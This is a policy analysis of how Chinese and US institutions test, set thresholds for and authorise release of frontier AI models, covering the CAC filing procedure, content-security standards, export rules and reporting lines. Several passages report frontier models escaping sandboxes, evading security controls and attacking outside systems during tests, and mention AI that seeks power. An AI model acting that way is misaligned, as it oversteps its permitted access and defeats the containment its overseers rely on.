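# How China's institutions evaluate and release frontier AI models, compared with the United States

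## What evaluation and release mean, and how the two governments are built

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Developers test these models before releasing them, and the governments of China and the United States have both built procedures around that testing. In China, a developer must submit assessments to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, data and AI services, before offering a generative AI service to the public. But no Chinese body has the specific job of testing frontier models for severe risks. The US government has a small centre for this inside the Commerce Department, which works through voluntary agreements with developers.

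Officials who want to attach duties to frontier models need a more precise definition than "at or near the highest capability", and the two governments use different criteria. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's list of controlled technology exports. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide to the draft by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a large model's core technology could come under control if the model reached any one of three thresholds: 10²⁶ floating-point operations of computation, 2 trillion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts), or a "world-leading" level of capability. In the United States, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency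 (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of cyber capabilities.

A small model that was unusually good at breaking into computers could therefore qualify under the American measure and fall below both of China's size thresholds. Size is easy to verify but only loosely related to danger. The American measure is more closely related to danger, but nobody outside the classified process can see what the threshold is.

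### Testing, setting a threshold, permitting release

Evaluation and release involve three separate acts that people often conflate. Testing a model means measuring something about it, such as how many software flaws it can find. Setting a threshold means deciding how much is too much. Authorising release means making an enforceable decision on whether the model can be released. A government may do one of these and leave the others to companies or to nobody.

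*Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, América TeVé's Spanish version of a November 2026 Associated Press report, describes AI testing as very different from US car safety, where one agency does much of the work. The road-safety regulator crashes cars with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and sets national standards.

Executive Order 14409 distinguishes between the test, the threshold and the release decision. The test is a classified cyber benchmark, and the threshold is the NSA director's designation of a model as "covered". This designation determines which models the arrangement applies to. The order does not set a level of risk at which a model should stay unreleased, or give any official the task of setting one. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The fact that the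 US government has tested a model therefore does not show that it could have stopped the model's release.

China links evaluation and release more closely than the United States does. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the China analyst Matt Sheehan describes a CAC system that combines mandatory registration, testing before deployment and technical standards for how to test. The test method and the clearance for release are therefore part of one procedure.

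### Two kinds of test

Sheehan writes that for most of the past five years, the CAC focused on the political risks of AI under the name "content security". Its main aim was to stop AI from disrupting China's existing controls on online content. A content-security test therefore checks whether a model's outputs follow rules on political, social and other prohibited content. In an invented example, a tester might enter the prompt "Write an essay arguing that the Communist Party should give up power", and the model would pass if it refused.

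A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could materially help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or act outside human control. One example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the Commerce Department's testing centre and published in late October 2026. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's research lead gave the sample question of how to synthesise a protein, since the same process can yield a good material or a bad one. The testers want to measure "uplift", or how much the model helps a person beyond what they already knew.

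Here a refusal settles much less. Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on the questions and found them about 50 per cent accurate in general, with the best at about 67 per cent. Even when a model recognised a query as possibly dual-use, it still answered in most cases. Accuracy and willingness to answer are separate quantities, and accuracy is the more stubborn of the two, because a user may find a way round a safeguard while the knowledge behind it stays put. (These are a company's own figures for its own product, and a written chemistry test is some distance from a weapon in a laboratory.)

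A model could therefore pass every content-security question and still write working attack code for anyone who asked, or fail on the essay about the Party despite having no dangerous skills.

The Chinese word *anquan* blurs the distinction because it means both safety and security. According to Sheehan, the CAC and the bodies under it have spent about two years widening their focus to include AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harms and the practical risks of AI agents, and a risk framework that two of those bodies published in 2025 gives loss of human control a prominent place. But when Chinese authorities began building a state-led safety benchmark in July 2026, the concerns named in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) included data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), neither of which is a dangerous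 capability in the sense above. Readers of a Chinese announcement about AI safety testing therefore need to check which risks the tests cover.

### Hosted, restricted and open-weight release

Release means making a model available outside its developer. In a hosted release, the model stays on computers that the developer controls, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can watch for misuse, add filters, close an account or switch the service off. In a restricted release, the developer picks the users. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Anthropic offers its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, for defensive security work. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download, run and modify.

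An open-weight release is the only kind a developer cannot withdraw. The developer can delete the files from its own page, but copies on other people's machines keep working, and it cannot see how they are used or force a fix onto them. Ding and Anderson say such models attract hackers because they can be run locally and their settings can be adjusted. They also cite researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike, who said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

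Developers and governments therefore have to take any action on an open-weight model before it is published. In 2026, Z.AI carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to vulnerabilities before it released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, while Alibaba released the latest edition of its Qwen series without weights. The founder of one Chinese safety firm told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive cyber material from the training data helps, but that he knew of no method that eliminates the risk.

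This matters more for China because its developers publish so many large models. *China's AI Policies*, a draft survey by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, counted 15 organisations in China and 4 in the United States that had published an original model of at least 250 billion parameters on the Hugging Face sharing platform since the start of 2025. The count leaves out American developers that keep their weights private, so it measures openness and is weak evidence of who has the strongest models.

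### Licences, filings and voluntary agreements

A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, and the authority may refuse to grant it. A filing means sending documents to the authority, and in its pure form the sender may then go ahead. A voluntary agreement binds only those who choose to enter it.

Chinese export law uses both licences and filings. According to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, an exporter of restricted technology needs a licence, whereas an exporter of unrestricted technology only has to register the contract. Since 16 October 2026, exporters of the technologies on the draft list must also register before they export, even though the list is still out for consultation. The firm warns clients not to mistake this registration for a licence. The registration is meant to let the ministry know what is leaving the country and to guard against potential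 risks.

The CAC's procedure for generative AI is called filing, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* treats it as the main clearance mechanism for such services. If a company cannot launch until the regulator accepts its papers, the filing works much like a licence.

American officials moved in the opposite direction. According to The Next Web, an early draft of the June order required a 90-day review before release, and Trump rejected that draft on 21 May. The version he signed lets developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". Those partners may get the model well before the public does. The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, called CAISI until autumn 2026) already had its own voluntary agreements.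 According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), these mainly concern cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

### The layers of government

Sheehan's charts of the Chinese system have three layers that matter for AI. Party commissions, which are bodies of the Communist Party's Central Committee, are at the top and set direction for ministries. The ministries and regulators in the middle layer have issued almost all of China's AI regulations. Staff at affiliated technical institutes and standards committees, the layer below, write the detailed standards and carry out testing, evaluation and certification. Sheehan calls the charts simplified and warns that any outsider's account of the internal politics is partly informed speculation.

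The layers overlap, since a single agency often serves as a commission's office. The CAC, for example, is the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, so the same organisation regulates companies and staffs the party body above it. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the major development plans, but Sheehan places real power with the Party, which exercises it through direct reporting lines or through party committees inside state organisations. In principle, a concern about AI-aided hacking is first expressed as a political instruction, then becomes a rule at a ministry or regulator, and finally a test method at a standards committee. Results should be reported back up the same chain. Outsiders can follow the downward steps fairly well because they produce published documents.

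In the United States, Congress passes statutes, which can place lasting duties on companies. The president issues executive orders, which direct federal agencies and which a later president can revoke. Agencies such as the NSA and the Commerce Department do the work, within the powers that statutes give them. Asia Society describes federal authority to monitor or evaluate frontier models, or to control their release, as "basically non-existent". But agencies can still restrict release under laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. By the same account, the Commerce Department used export-control rules in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

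US states add a further layer of regulation. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, carries penalties of up to $1 million. China has no comparable layer because a local regulation that contradicts national law is invalid there, as Jernite and colleagues explain.

Asia Society's analysts see an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, meaning that the ability to test frontier models and the power to act on the results belong to different institutions. Their American example is CAISI, which can test models but does not control their release. In China, they point to technical institutes that may be able to assess models but cannot set national-security priorities. The argument rests largely on formal mandates, so it needs checking against actual releases, where a company's own caution or private guidance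 from an official may matter more.

### Why 2026

The question became urgent in 2026 because models had become good at hacking. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) notes that the June order followed reports that frontier models could find and exploit software flaws at scale. Over the summer Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had evaded security controls and attacked outside websites. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had finalised its voluntary testing framework by 4 August.

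Amid the same worry, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a government dialogue on AI around their May summit, and in September they settled on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said in a speech that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). When the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

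### Rules on paper and practice

Outsiders piece together how the two systems work from several kinds of evidence. Organisation charts and appointments show who reports to whom, but not who prevails in a disagreement. Legal texts set out duties but seldom reveal how strictly officials apply them. A technical institute's test reports show only as much of what its staff can measure as they chose to publish. Foreign tests and audits of company disclosures provide an outside check, but usually without access to communications between the company and the regulator. Histories of particular releases give the best evidence of who made the decision, but much of that evidence comes from the companies themselves. Specialists fill the gaps with their own judgement and with private conversations that nobody else can verify.

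In both countries, practice differs from the written rules. Sheehan reports that after ChatGPT appeared, China's leaders apparently gave the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, the job of coordinating AI policy across ministries. They never made the role public, and he cannot confirm how it works. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 does not require the Commerce Department's testing centre to withhold its findings, but Asia Society notes that administration officials reportedly directed the centre that same June to pause publishing its model evaluations.

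## Who is responsible in China, from organisation charts and appointments

Nine Chinese institutions have some power over frontier models, each with different powers. One can keep a model off the public market, another can stop it from leaving the country, and others can fund it, write standards for it or pursue people who misuse it. Organisation charts and official appointments show this division of powers fairly well. They are much less useful for identifying who would act first if a model turned out to be dangerous, because China has not assigned that responsibility to anyone.

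### What each body can do about a model

The CAC has the most direct control. Sheehan describes it as the lead author and enforcer of China's binding AI rules, which cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-generated content. Two technical bodies work under it: TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, and CNCERT, which coordinates the response to computer security emergencies. Because the CAC runs a filing procedure and has this technical staff, it comes closer than any other Chinese agency to combining testing with authority, although it built the procedure to police content.

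Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, claimed a wider remit on 1 December 2026 in *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* (2026), an article for the party journal *Qiushi*. He wrote that governance had expanded from information to include data, algorithms, large models and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). Regulators used to manage mainly content, he added, and now must also manage behaviour and the actors behind it. The article is about order on the internet, however, and covers large models alongside online rumours and fraud.

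The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) co-signs the CAC's AI rules and does much of the technical work behind them. Its institutes, such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), carry out testing and certification. MIIT also has to get AI into factories, so the same officials promote the technology and check it. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) describes a June 2025 meeting at which the ministry ordered the use of large models in key industries and also called for deepfake detection and new ethical rules.

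The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planner, influences funding and computing infrastructure. Asia Society does not consider it primarily a technical agency and says the NDRC's AI work is mostly about data centres and industrial policy. The NDRC matters for frontier models because of a coordinating role that the leadership has never announced.

The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) used to have more influence over AI rules. It was probably the lead author of the 2017 national AI plan, and its expert committees wrote early ethics principles. Since a 2023 reorganisation, it has concentrated on advising the leadership about science strategy and on funding large projects. People in China told Sheehan that it should now be "the OSTP of China", referring to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. MOST could warn the leadership about where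 AI is heading, but it has little say over any particular product.

Two security ministries deal with cyber threats. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, regulates companies' network security and enforces cybercrime law. The Ministry of State Security is an intelligence service, and Sheehan says it takes part in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities. Its minister, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI risk on 13 September 2026. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, he called for an AI safety supervision platform, better monitoring and early warning, and regular guidance for companies and government departments. The officials best placed to recognise a model with dangerous hacking abilities may therefore work for an intelligence agency, whose test results outsiders are unlikely to see.

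The Ministry of Commerce controls exports, so it can affect where a model's technology goes, but it has no general power over the model's launch in China. The NDRC or another higher-ranking body can intervene in sensitive export cases, according to Asia Society.

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents China abroad. Its Department of Arms Control coordinates AI policy inside the ministry, and the department's chief has the title of coordinator for AI affairs. Asia Society judges that the ministry lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the agencies that manage AI at home, and that it depends heavily on outside scholars, particularly at Tsinghua University.

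The military can follow frontier AI and report on it without going through a civilian ministry, using its own "rapid response" groups. The science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission has run these groups since 2018 to find commercial breakthroughs and connect them to military users. Asia Society cites visible activity in Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen, and open records suggesting that the local groups kept working through recent purges of the armed forces. It does not describe the groups as having any say over civilian releases.

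### The lines upward

The Politburo is the Communist Party's top leadership body, and its Standing Committee is the inner group around Xi Jinping. On his more detailed chart, Sheehan labels organisations with the Politburo or Standing Committee member who has the most influence over them.

The CAC has the most direct line to the top leadership, because Cai Qi now chairs the party's cyberspace commission above it, a post Xi used to hold. Cai ranks fifth on the Standing Committee, is Xi's chief of staff, and has a position on the Central National Security Commission. Zhuang runs both the CAC and the cyberspace commission's office, and is a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. Asia Society says these three roles tie AI regulation directly to the apparatus of information control.

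MOST has had a similar arrangement since 2023, when the Party revived the Central Science and Technology Commission and made the ministry its office. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier and sixth-ranked member of the Standing Committee, chairs the commission, and the science minister, Yin Hejun, directs its office. The commission helps coordinate state-backed programmes in AI, semiconductors and data infrastructure, so it mainly builds capability. Ding also emphasised capability in October 2026 when he inaugurated a new state-owned data company, which he called important for seizing the opportunities of AI, according to UDN's *把握AI發展先機 中國國家數據集團成立*.

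The NDRC also formally answers to Ding, because his State Council portfolio includes economic planning. However, its personal ties are to He Lifeng, a vice premier who sits on the Politburo but not on its Standing Committee. He Lifeng was vice-chair and then chair of the NDRC between 2014 and 2022, and his protégé Zheng Shanjie now runs it. He Lifeng also heads the office of the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs and Premier Li Qiang vice-chairs. Sheehan says he does not know whether these ties give the NDRC more support at the top or just more people to satisfy.

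MIIT reports to Zhang Guoqing, another vice premier who sits on the Politburo but not on its Standing Committee. He oversees industry, the spread of information technology and state-owned assets. China sent him to the Paris AI summit in 2025, after sending a MOST vice-minister to the British one in 2023. Sheehan attributes the change to differences between the summits. Paris had a different emphasis, and its invitation came early and at leader level, while Chinese leaders believed the British invitation had come at the last minute. The choice of Zhang therefore may not mean that influence has shifted from MOST to MIIT.

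Asia Society reads this spread as deliberate. Since the 2022 party congress, Xi has balanced his senior colleagues' portfolios and has not put AI under a single chain of command. The government-side reporting lines meet under Li Qiang, and only Xi is above all the lines.

Trump chose a more centralised arrangement on 4 October 2026. Xinhua's *特朗普宣布组建"超级智能工作组"* (2026) reported that he had formed a "Super Intelligence" task force to coordinate federal work. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton is among its leaders, and the task force reports directly to the president and his chief of staff.

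No equivalent Chinese commission had come to light by the start of December. The closest body is a leading group (a committee that spans several ministries) on the semiconductor industry. According to Asia Society, the group reportedly has its office at the NDRC and includes an AI unit under Huang Ru, a microelectronics scientist and NDRC vice-chair. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that no commission exists, because the leadership did not announce the NDRC's coordinating role either.

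Several posts below the top leaders changed hands in 2026. In June the State Council moved Liu Sushe out of his post as a deputy head of the NDRC and removed Chen Jiachang as a vice minister at MOST (Xinhua, *State Council appoints, removes officials*, 2026). Three weeks later it appointed Yue Xiuhu to the NDRC and Zhang Guangjun to MOST at the same ranks (Xinhua, 26 June). On 20 September it made Zhang Yongjun a deputy director of the CAC, replacing Niu Yibing, and Yu Xiaohui a vice minister at MIIT (Xinhua, *China's State Council appoints, removes officials*, 2026).

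Yu's appointment could matter most for testing. Someone named Yu Xiaohui was president of CAICT, a testing institute under the ministry, for years. Xinhua's short notice gives no biography, but if this is the same person, a former head of that institute has joined the ministry's leadership.

These notices cover government posts but not the chairs of party commissions, so it is hardest to find out when someone held the positions with the most power over AI.

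| Official | Post that bears on AI | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Zhuang Rongwen | Director of the CAC and of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission's office | 1 December 2026, his *Qiushi* article |
| Cai Qi | Chair of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Mid-2026, Sheehan |
| Ding Xuexiang | Vice premier and chair of the Central Science and Technology Commission | Vice premier in October 2026, UDN; chair in mid-2026, Sheehan |
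| Yin Hejun | Minister of science and technology | Mid-2026, Sheehan |
| He Lifeng | Vice premier with personal ties to the NDRC | Mid-2026, Sheehan |
| Zheng Shanjie | Chair of the NDRC | Mid-2026, Sheehan |
| Zhang Guoqing | Vice premier over MIIT | Mid-2026, Asia Society |
| Chen Yixin | Minister of state security | September 2026, Lianhe Zaobao |

### The NDRC's unannounced role

Before 2023, the NDRC's role in AI was mainly to build computing infrastructure. Then ChatGPT appeared, and the gap with the United States alarmed China's leaders. After two years of cracking down on technology companies, they began to reconsider the balance between controlling and encouraging them. Sheehan traces the NDRC's coordinating role to this reassessment. The choice makes some sense, since a planning agency has more reason than a content regulator to worry about how a rule might hurt the economy.

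The decision has not been published, so the evidence for it is circumstantial, but the signatures on the rules are public. Sheehan finds that the NDRC has been the second-listed signatory on key AI regulations since mid-2023. It was also one of three agencies behind a May 2026 policy on AI agents, along with the CAC and MIIT, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Its place on the list may partly reflect protocol, because the NDRC is a senior body that would be listed ahead of most ministries anyway. It is harder to explain by protocol why an agency with little previous role in AI policy moved near the top of the list within months of ChatGPT's release.

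According to the public record, the NDRC leads and coordinates the implementation of AI+, the State Council's August 2025 programme for spreading AI through the economy and society. The programme has milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. But a mandate to spread AI does not include deciding which models are too dangerous.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutes, represents China among national AI safety institutes. It is formally outside the government, but Sheehan and others heard that it comes under the NDRC.

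Sheehan has heard, but could not confirm, that an NDRC vice-chair leads a working group drawn from across the government. This could be Huang Ru, the vice-chair who Asia Society says is in charge of an AI unit. The working group and the AI unit may be the same body, or they may be unrelated. Asia Society also says the NDRC appears to rely on task forces with staff from other ministries and from its local counterparts. Such a group could meet regularly without appearing on an organisation chart.

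All this is good evidence that the NDRC helps to shape AI rules, but weak evidence that it can settle a dispute between, say, the CAC and MIIT over a particular model, because no public account describes it doing so.

### A warning on its way up

Suppose testers at CNCERT find that an unreleased Chinese model can break into a power grid's control systems without human help. The developer plans to publish the weights in two weeks.

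CNCERT has a documented reporting line to the CAC, which it works under. It is an inference that the testers would use this line to report a model capable of carrying out an attack, since an emergency team usually handles attacks that have already happened. Zhuang directs both the CAC and the office of the party commission above it, so a report that reached him at the CAC would also reach the head of that office. Cai is documented as the commission's chair, and a report that reached him would reach a member of the Standing Committee.

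Asia Society thinks threat assessments from the CAC are "likely to move quickly toward the top leadership". This is a reasonable inference from the organisation chart, but neither Asia Society nor Sheehan gives an example of a model's test results being passed up this way. It is also unclear whether Cai would take the matter to Xi, put it before the whole Standing Committee or send it back down for a second opinion.

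If CAICT made the same discovery, the warning would go first to MIIT, which oversees CAICT, and then to Zhang Guoqing, whose portfolio includes the ministry. Both of these steps are documented. But Zhang is not on the Standing Committee, so someone else would have to take the warning further. Li Qiang is the obvious person, since the vice premiers work under him, but it is unknown whether Zhang would go to him about a single model. MIIT might instead tell the NDRC, as the coordinator of AI policy, and the NDRC might tell Ding. That route depends on an unpublished role at one step and on an assumption about how officials would use that role at the next.

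The MIIT route is longer, and officials on it have more reason to hesitate because their ministry is responsible for the growth of the industry that the warning would hurt. On the CAC route, officials who have spent their careers on online content might not see why a hacking score matters. Both concerns are speculative and wouldn't show up on an organisation chart, but either problem could use up the two weeks.

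State security's own testers might find the problem first. They would then report it through intelligence channels, and Cai's seat on the National Security Commission suggests that he could see the report there as well. This might be the best outcome for the power grid, but it would leave the least public evidence of how the system worked.

The American path is shorter on paper, because Executive Order 14409 has one official designate covered models. But the order does not let that official stop a release, whereas a warning that reached Cai would reach someone the CAC has to obey.

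### What the leaders have said about human control

Xi said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", according to Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, which carries a Reuters report. In the longer extract in Mail.ru's *Си Цзиньпин призвал создать справедливую мировую систему управления ИИ*, he also called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and response. These are roughly the functions that China has not assigned to anyone for frontier models. But Xi was addressing an international audience, and the reported remarks do not name a Chinese institution that should build these systems.

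Xi Jinping had already accepted one specific limit on AI in November 2024, when he and President Biden affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 Asia Society still counted this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

The word "controllable" is common in Chinese speeches on technology and can mean either free of dependence on foreign suppliers or under the control of its developers. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China needed "autonomous and controllable" AI software and hardware. Johnson takes this as a call for Chinese sovereignty over the technology, from chips to models. A model that escaped its developers could still be "controllable" in this sense. In the same speech, Xi urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.

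Li Qiang came closer to the other meaning when he opened the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 3 November 2026. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *李强出席乌镇互联网大会开幕式*, he said that people must stay dominant and machines must be their trustworthy tools. He also asked for more controllable innovation and tighter security, but the reported remarks, like those in Xi's speech, are too general for an official to work out what to test.

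Lower-ranking officials have been more specific. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a deputy bureau head at the CAC, warned that some frontier models had escaped their sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) and gained access to real outside systems during safety tests. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* lists this among five security challenges. Wang also complained that some countries produce misleading test reports on AI models to discredit others. Zhuang's *把握数智发展时代潮流 促进网络空间命运与共* (2026), an article for the magazine *China Cyberspace*, lists autonomous intrusion by agents among the risks reshaping cybersecurity.

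In his article, state security minister Chen Yixin ranks political security first among six AI risks, citing deepfakes and mass-produced rumours that hostile forces could use against the system. Cyberattacks come second. According to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, Chen said Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber mark a new phase in which attack and defence are fully automated. The other four risks are leaks of secrets, technological monopoly, disruption of social governance and changes in warfare. The list has no separate entry for a model acting against its own developers.

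Both of the models he named are American. Chinese models can cause the same trouble. Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute in August, according to the Reuters report in The Standard. If China's top leaders hear about loss of control mainly as a problem at American companies, they may first strengthen China's networks and leave testing Chinese models for later. This is an inference from a few speeches, and private briefings could be very different.

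Technical documents use the strongest language about AI's risks. Prothom Alo reports that a safety framework issued under the CAC's guidance in 2024 said future AI might seek power and compete with humans for control, and that a later expert commentary on the CAC's website referred to risks to human survival. The leaders' reported remarks are much milder. In August 2026, Foreign Ministry official Sun Xiaobo told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. Such a law could assign frontier testing to a named body, but he did not say it would.

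### Rivalry and personal ties

Some links on Sheehan's detailed chart are dashed lines. In some places a dashed line means control that exists on paper but not in reality, and in others it means the reverse.

A chart from 2025 shows CnAISDA but not the competition within the bureaucracy that reportedly preceded it. In 2024 Chinese experts were pressing the government to set up an AI safety institute, partly so that China might be invited to join a new international network of such institutes. Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy competed for control of it. The government eventually chose CnAISDA, an association of existing organisations, and it is unclear whether the association has any power beyond that of its members.

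Control over data has moved in a similar way. The CAC used to lead on data policy and emphasised regulation. In 2023 the government shifted some of that power to a new National Data Administration, created under the NDRC to get more economic value out of data. The agency's first director came from the CAC, which Sheehan suggests may have been a political compromise. MOST also lost influence. It had led the early push for ethics reviews in sensitive areas of science, but MIIT took the lead when these became a final regulation in 2025.

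Formal portfolios do not show who takes charge of a project either. The data company that Ding inaugurated in October 2026 reports to the commission that supervises state-owned enterprises, according to The News' *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*. Asia Society places that commission in Zhang Guoqing's portfolio. Outsiders cannot tell from the ceremony which of the two men was in charge of the project. Ding may have presided because he is more senior, or because data falls under the NDRC and so within his own portfolio.

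The same uncertainty affects the NDRC, where He Lifeng's network reportedly keeps its influence despite Ding's formal portfolio. If the two men disagreed about holding back a Chinese company's best model, Ding would have the formal authority, but Zheng Shanjie might not side with him because he owes much of his career to He.

Chinese officials acknowledge part of the problem. In his *Qiushi* article, Zhuang wrote that the hardest problems of internet governance now often involve several departments, which must coordinate better. He asked for mechanisms to share information, assess problems jointly and enforce the law together. He was writing about online disorder, and the CAC has far less experience testing models for dangerous capabilities.

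## What China requires before release, from the legal texts

China has no general AI law. The National People's Congress, the country's legislature, put one in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft had appeared, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a 2026 lawyers' guide. Developers have to work out their duties from separate rules that regulators wrote for particular products and risks. For a chatbot, the most important of these is the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. To comply, a developer has to show that its training data are lawful and that its model's answers stay within the rules on content, but not how much the model could help a hacker.

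Scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed a law that would create a dedicated AI regulator, set special duties for foundation models and require licences for high-risk AI activities. The proposal has no legal force, but it is a fair guide to what the present rules lack.

### Which services have to file

The Interim Measures cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in China. Among these, companies must file if their services have "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilisation capabilities", phrases from the CAC's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. According to Legal 500, they must complete the filing, and in some cases a security assessment, before launch.

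Neither phrase has a numerical threshold. In practice, almost any general-purpose chatbot with a public website qualifies, since people can ask it about the news. A company that builds its product on a model someone else has already filed usually completes a simpler registration with the provincial cyberspace office.

These criteria concern a model's audience, not its capability. A mediocre model that writes essays for the public must go through the procedure, but a laboratory can keep a much stronger model for internal use without doing so.

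### From the developer's own tests to a filing number

The developer first tests its own model or pays a testing firm to do it. The method comes from GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard on basic security for generative AI services that took effect on 1 November 2025. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard and "GB" a mandatory one. Recommended standards are not legally enforceable, but according to Legal 500, regulators widely refer to them when judging compliance. A developer could try to prove its service safe in another way, but it would have to persuade officials who expect to see the standard's figures.

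Testers first check a random sample of at least 4,000 items of training data by hand. At least 96 per cent of the sample must be free of the 31 risks listed in the standard, which fall into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for specialised uses such as medicine.

The developer then writes banks of questions covering these risks and puts a sample of them to the model.

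| Test of the model's answers | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The last test stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses every question. It covers subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, on which a cautious developer might prefer the model not to answer.

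Next, the developer sends the provincial cyberspace office its documents, including the self-assessment report, the user agreement, the instructions given to the people who labelled the training data, the list of blocked keywords and the question bank. The provincial office checks them and passes them to the national CAC. Officials can also put their own questions to the model through test accounts and an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Historically, they have not received the model's weights.

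Officials who test a model through an account see it as its users will, with its filters running. They can't retrain it or remove its refusals, so they can't find out how it would respond without them. This is a reasonable test for a hosted service, because users can't make those changes either. But with an open-weight model, anyone with the files and some skill can remove the behaviour that the officials checked.

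If the CAC accepts the filing, it issues a number and publishes the entry. Legally, this is still a filing, and the 2022 algorithm rules let a provider submit one up to ten working days after starting a service. Under the procedure for generative AI, however, the CAC must accept the filing before the service launches, and developers had to wait for this in 2023. The CAC can therefore refuse a launch, but this power rests more on its practice than on a clear grant of licensing power with published grounds for refusal.

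Acceptance does not protect a company from later action. In April 2026 the CAC began a nationwide campaign against unlawful AI applications. According to Legal 500, its targets included failure to file, weak security review and missing labels on AI-generated content. In June the CAC opened a public platform for complaints about AI.

### A model that passes

In a hypothetical example, testers at a Hangzhou company put 1,000 questions from the general bank to their model and judge 930 of the answers (93 per cent) acceptable. The model refuses 291 of 300 questions that it should refuse (97 per cent) and 9 of 300 that it should answer (3 per cent), so it passes all three tests. It would still have passed with 100 unacceptable answers in the first test and 15 missed refusals in the second.

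A 90 per cent pass mark makes sense for harms that depend on volume, such as biased or politically forbidden text, but much less sense where one correct answer could do the damage. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in every 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would miss the problem about 37 per cent of the time (0.999 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.37). If one dangerous answer did turn up, the model would still pass.

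The company's question bank may well include a request for a nerve agent recipe, because the first group of risks includes terrorism and national security. If the model refuses, the tester marks the answer correct without learning whether the model could have produced the recipe.

The results are even less informative about hacking ability. The three tests consist of questions and answers. To measure hacking ability, testers would have to give the model tools and a practice network, tell it to break in, and record how far it got. The filing for our Hangzhou model would look the same whether the model failed at the first password or took over the whole network.

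The standard may still be well designed for its own purpose. It is quite demanding about content, and its limit on refusals is a good idea that testers in other countries could copy.

### Weights, internal use and customers abroad

The Interim Measures attach duties to services, so it is unclear how they apply to a release of model weights alone. Nothing in their scope clearly requires a Chinese developer to file if it puts weights on a foreign platform and runs no service for the public in China. If a second company uses those weights to run a chatbot for Chinese users, that company becomes the provider. This is an interpretation of the text, and the CAC may take a broader view in a particular case. The gap is also narrower in practice because the big developers tend to run Chinese chatbots based on the same models and have to file for those.

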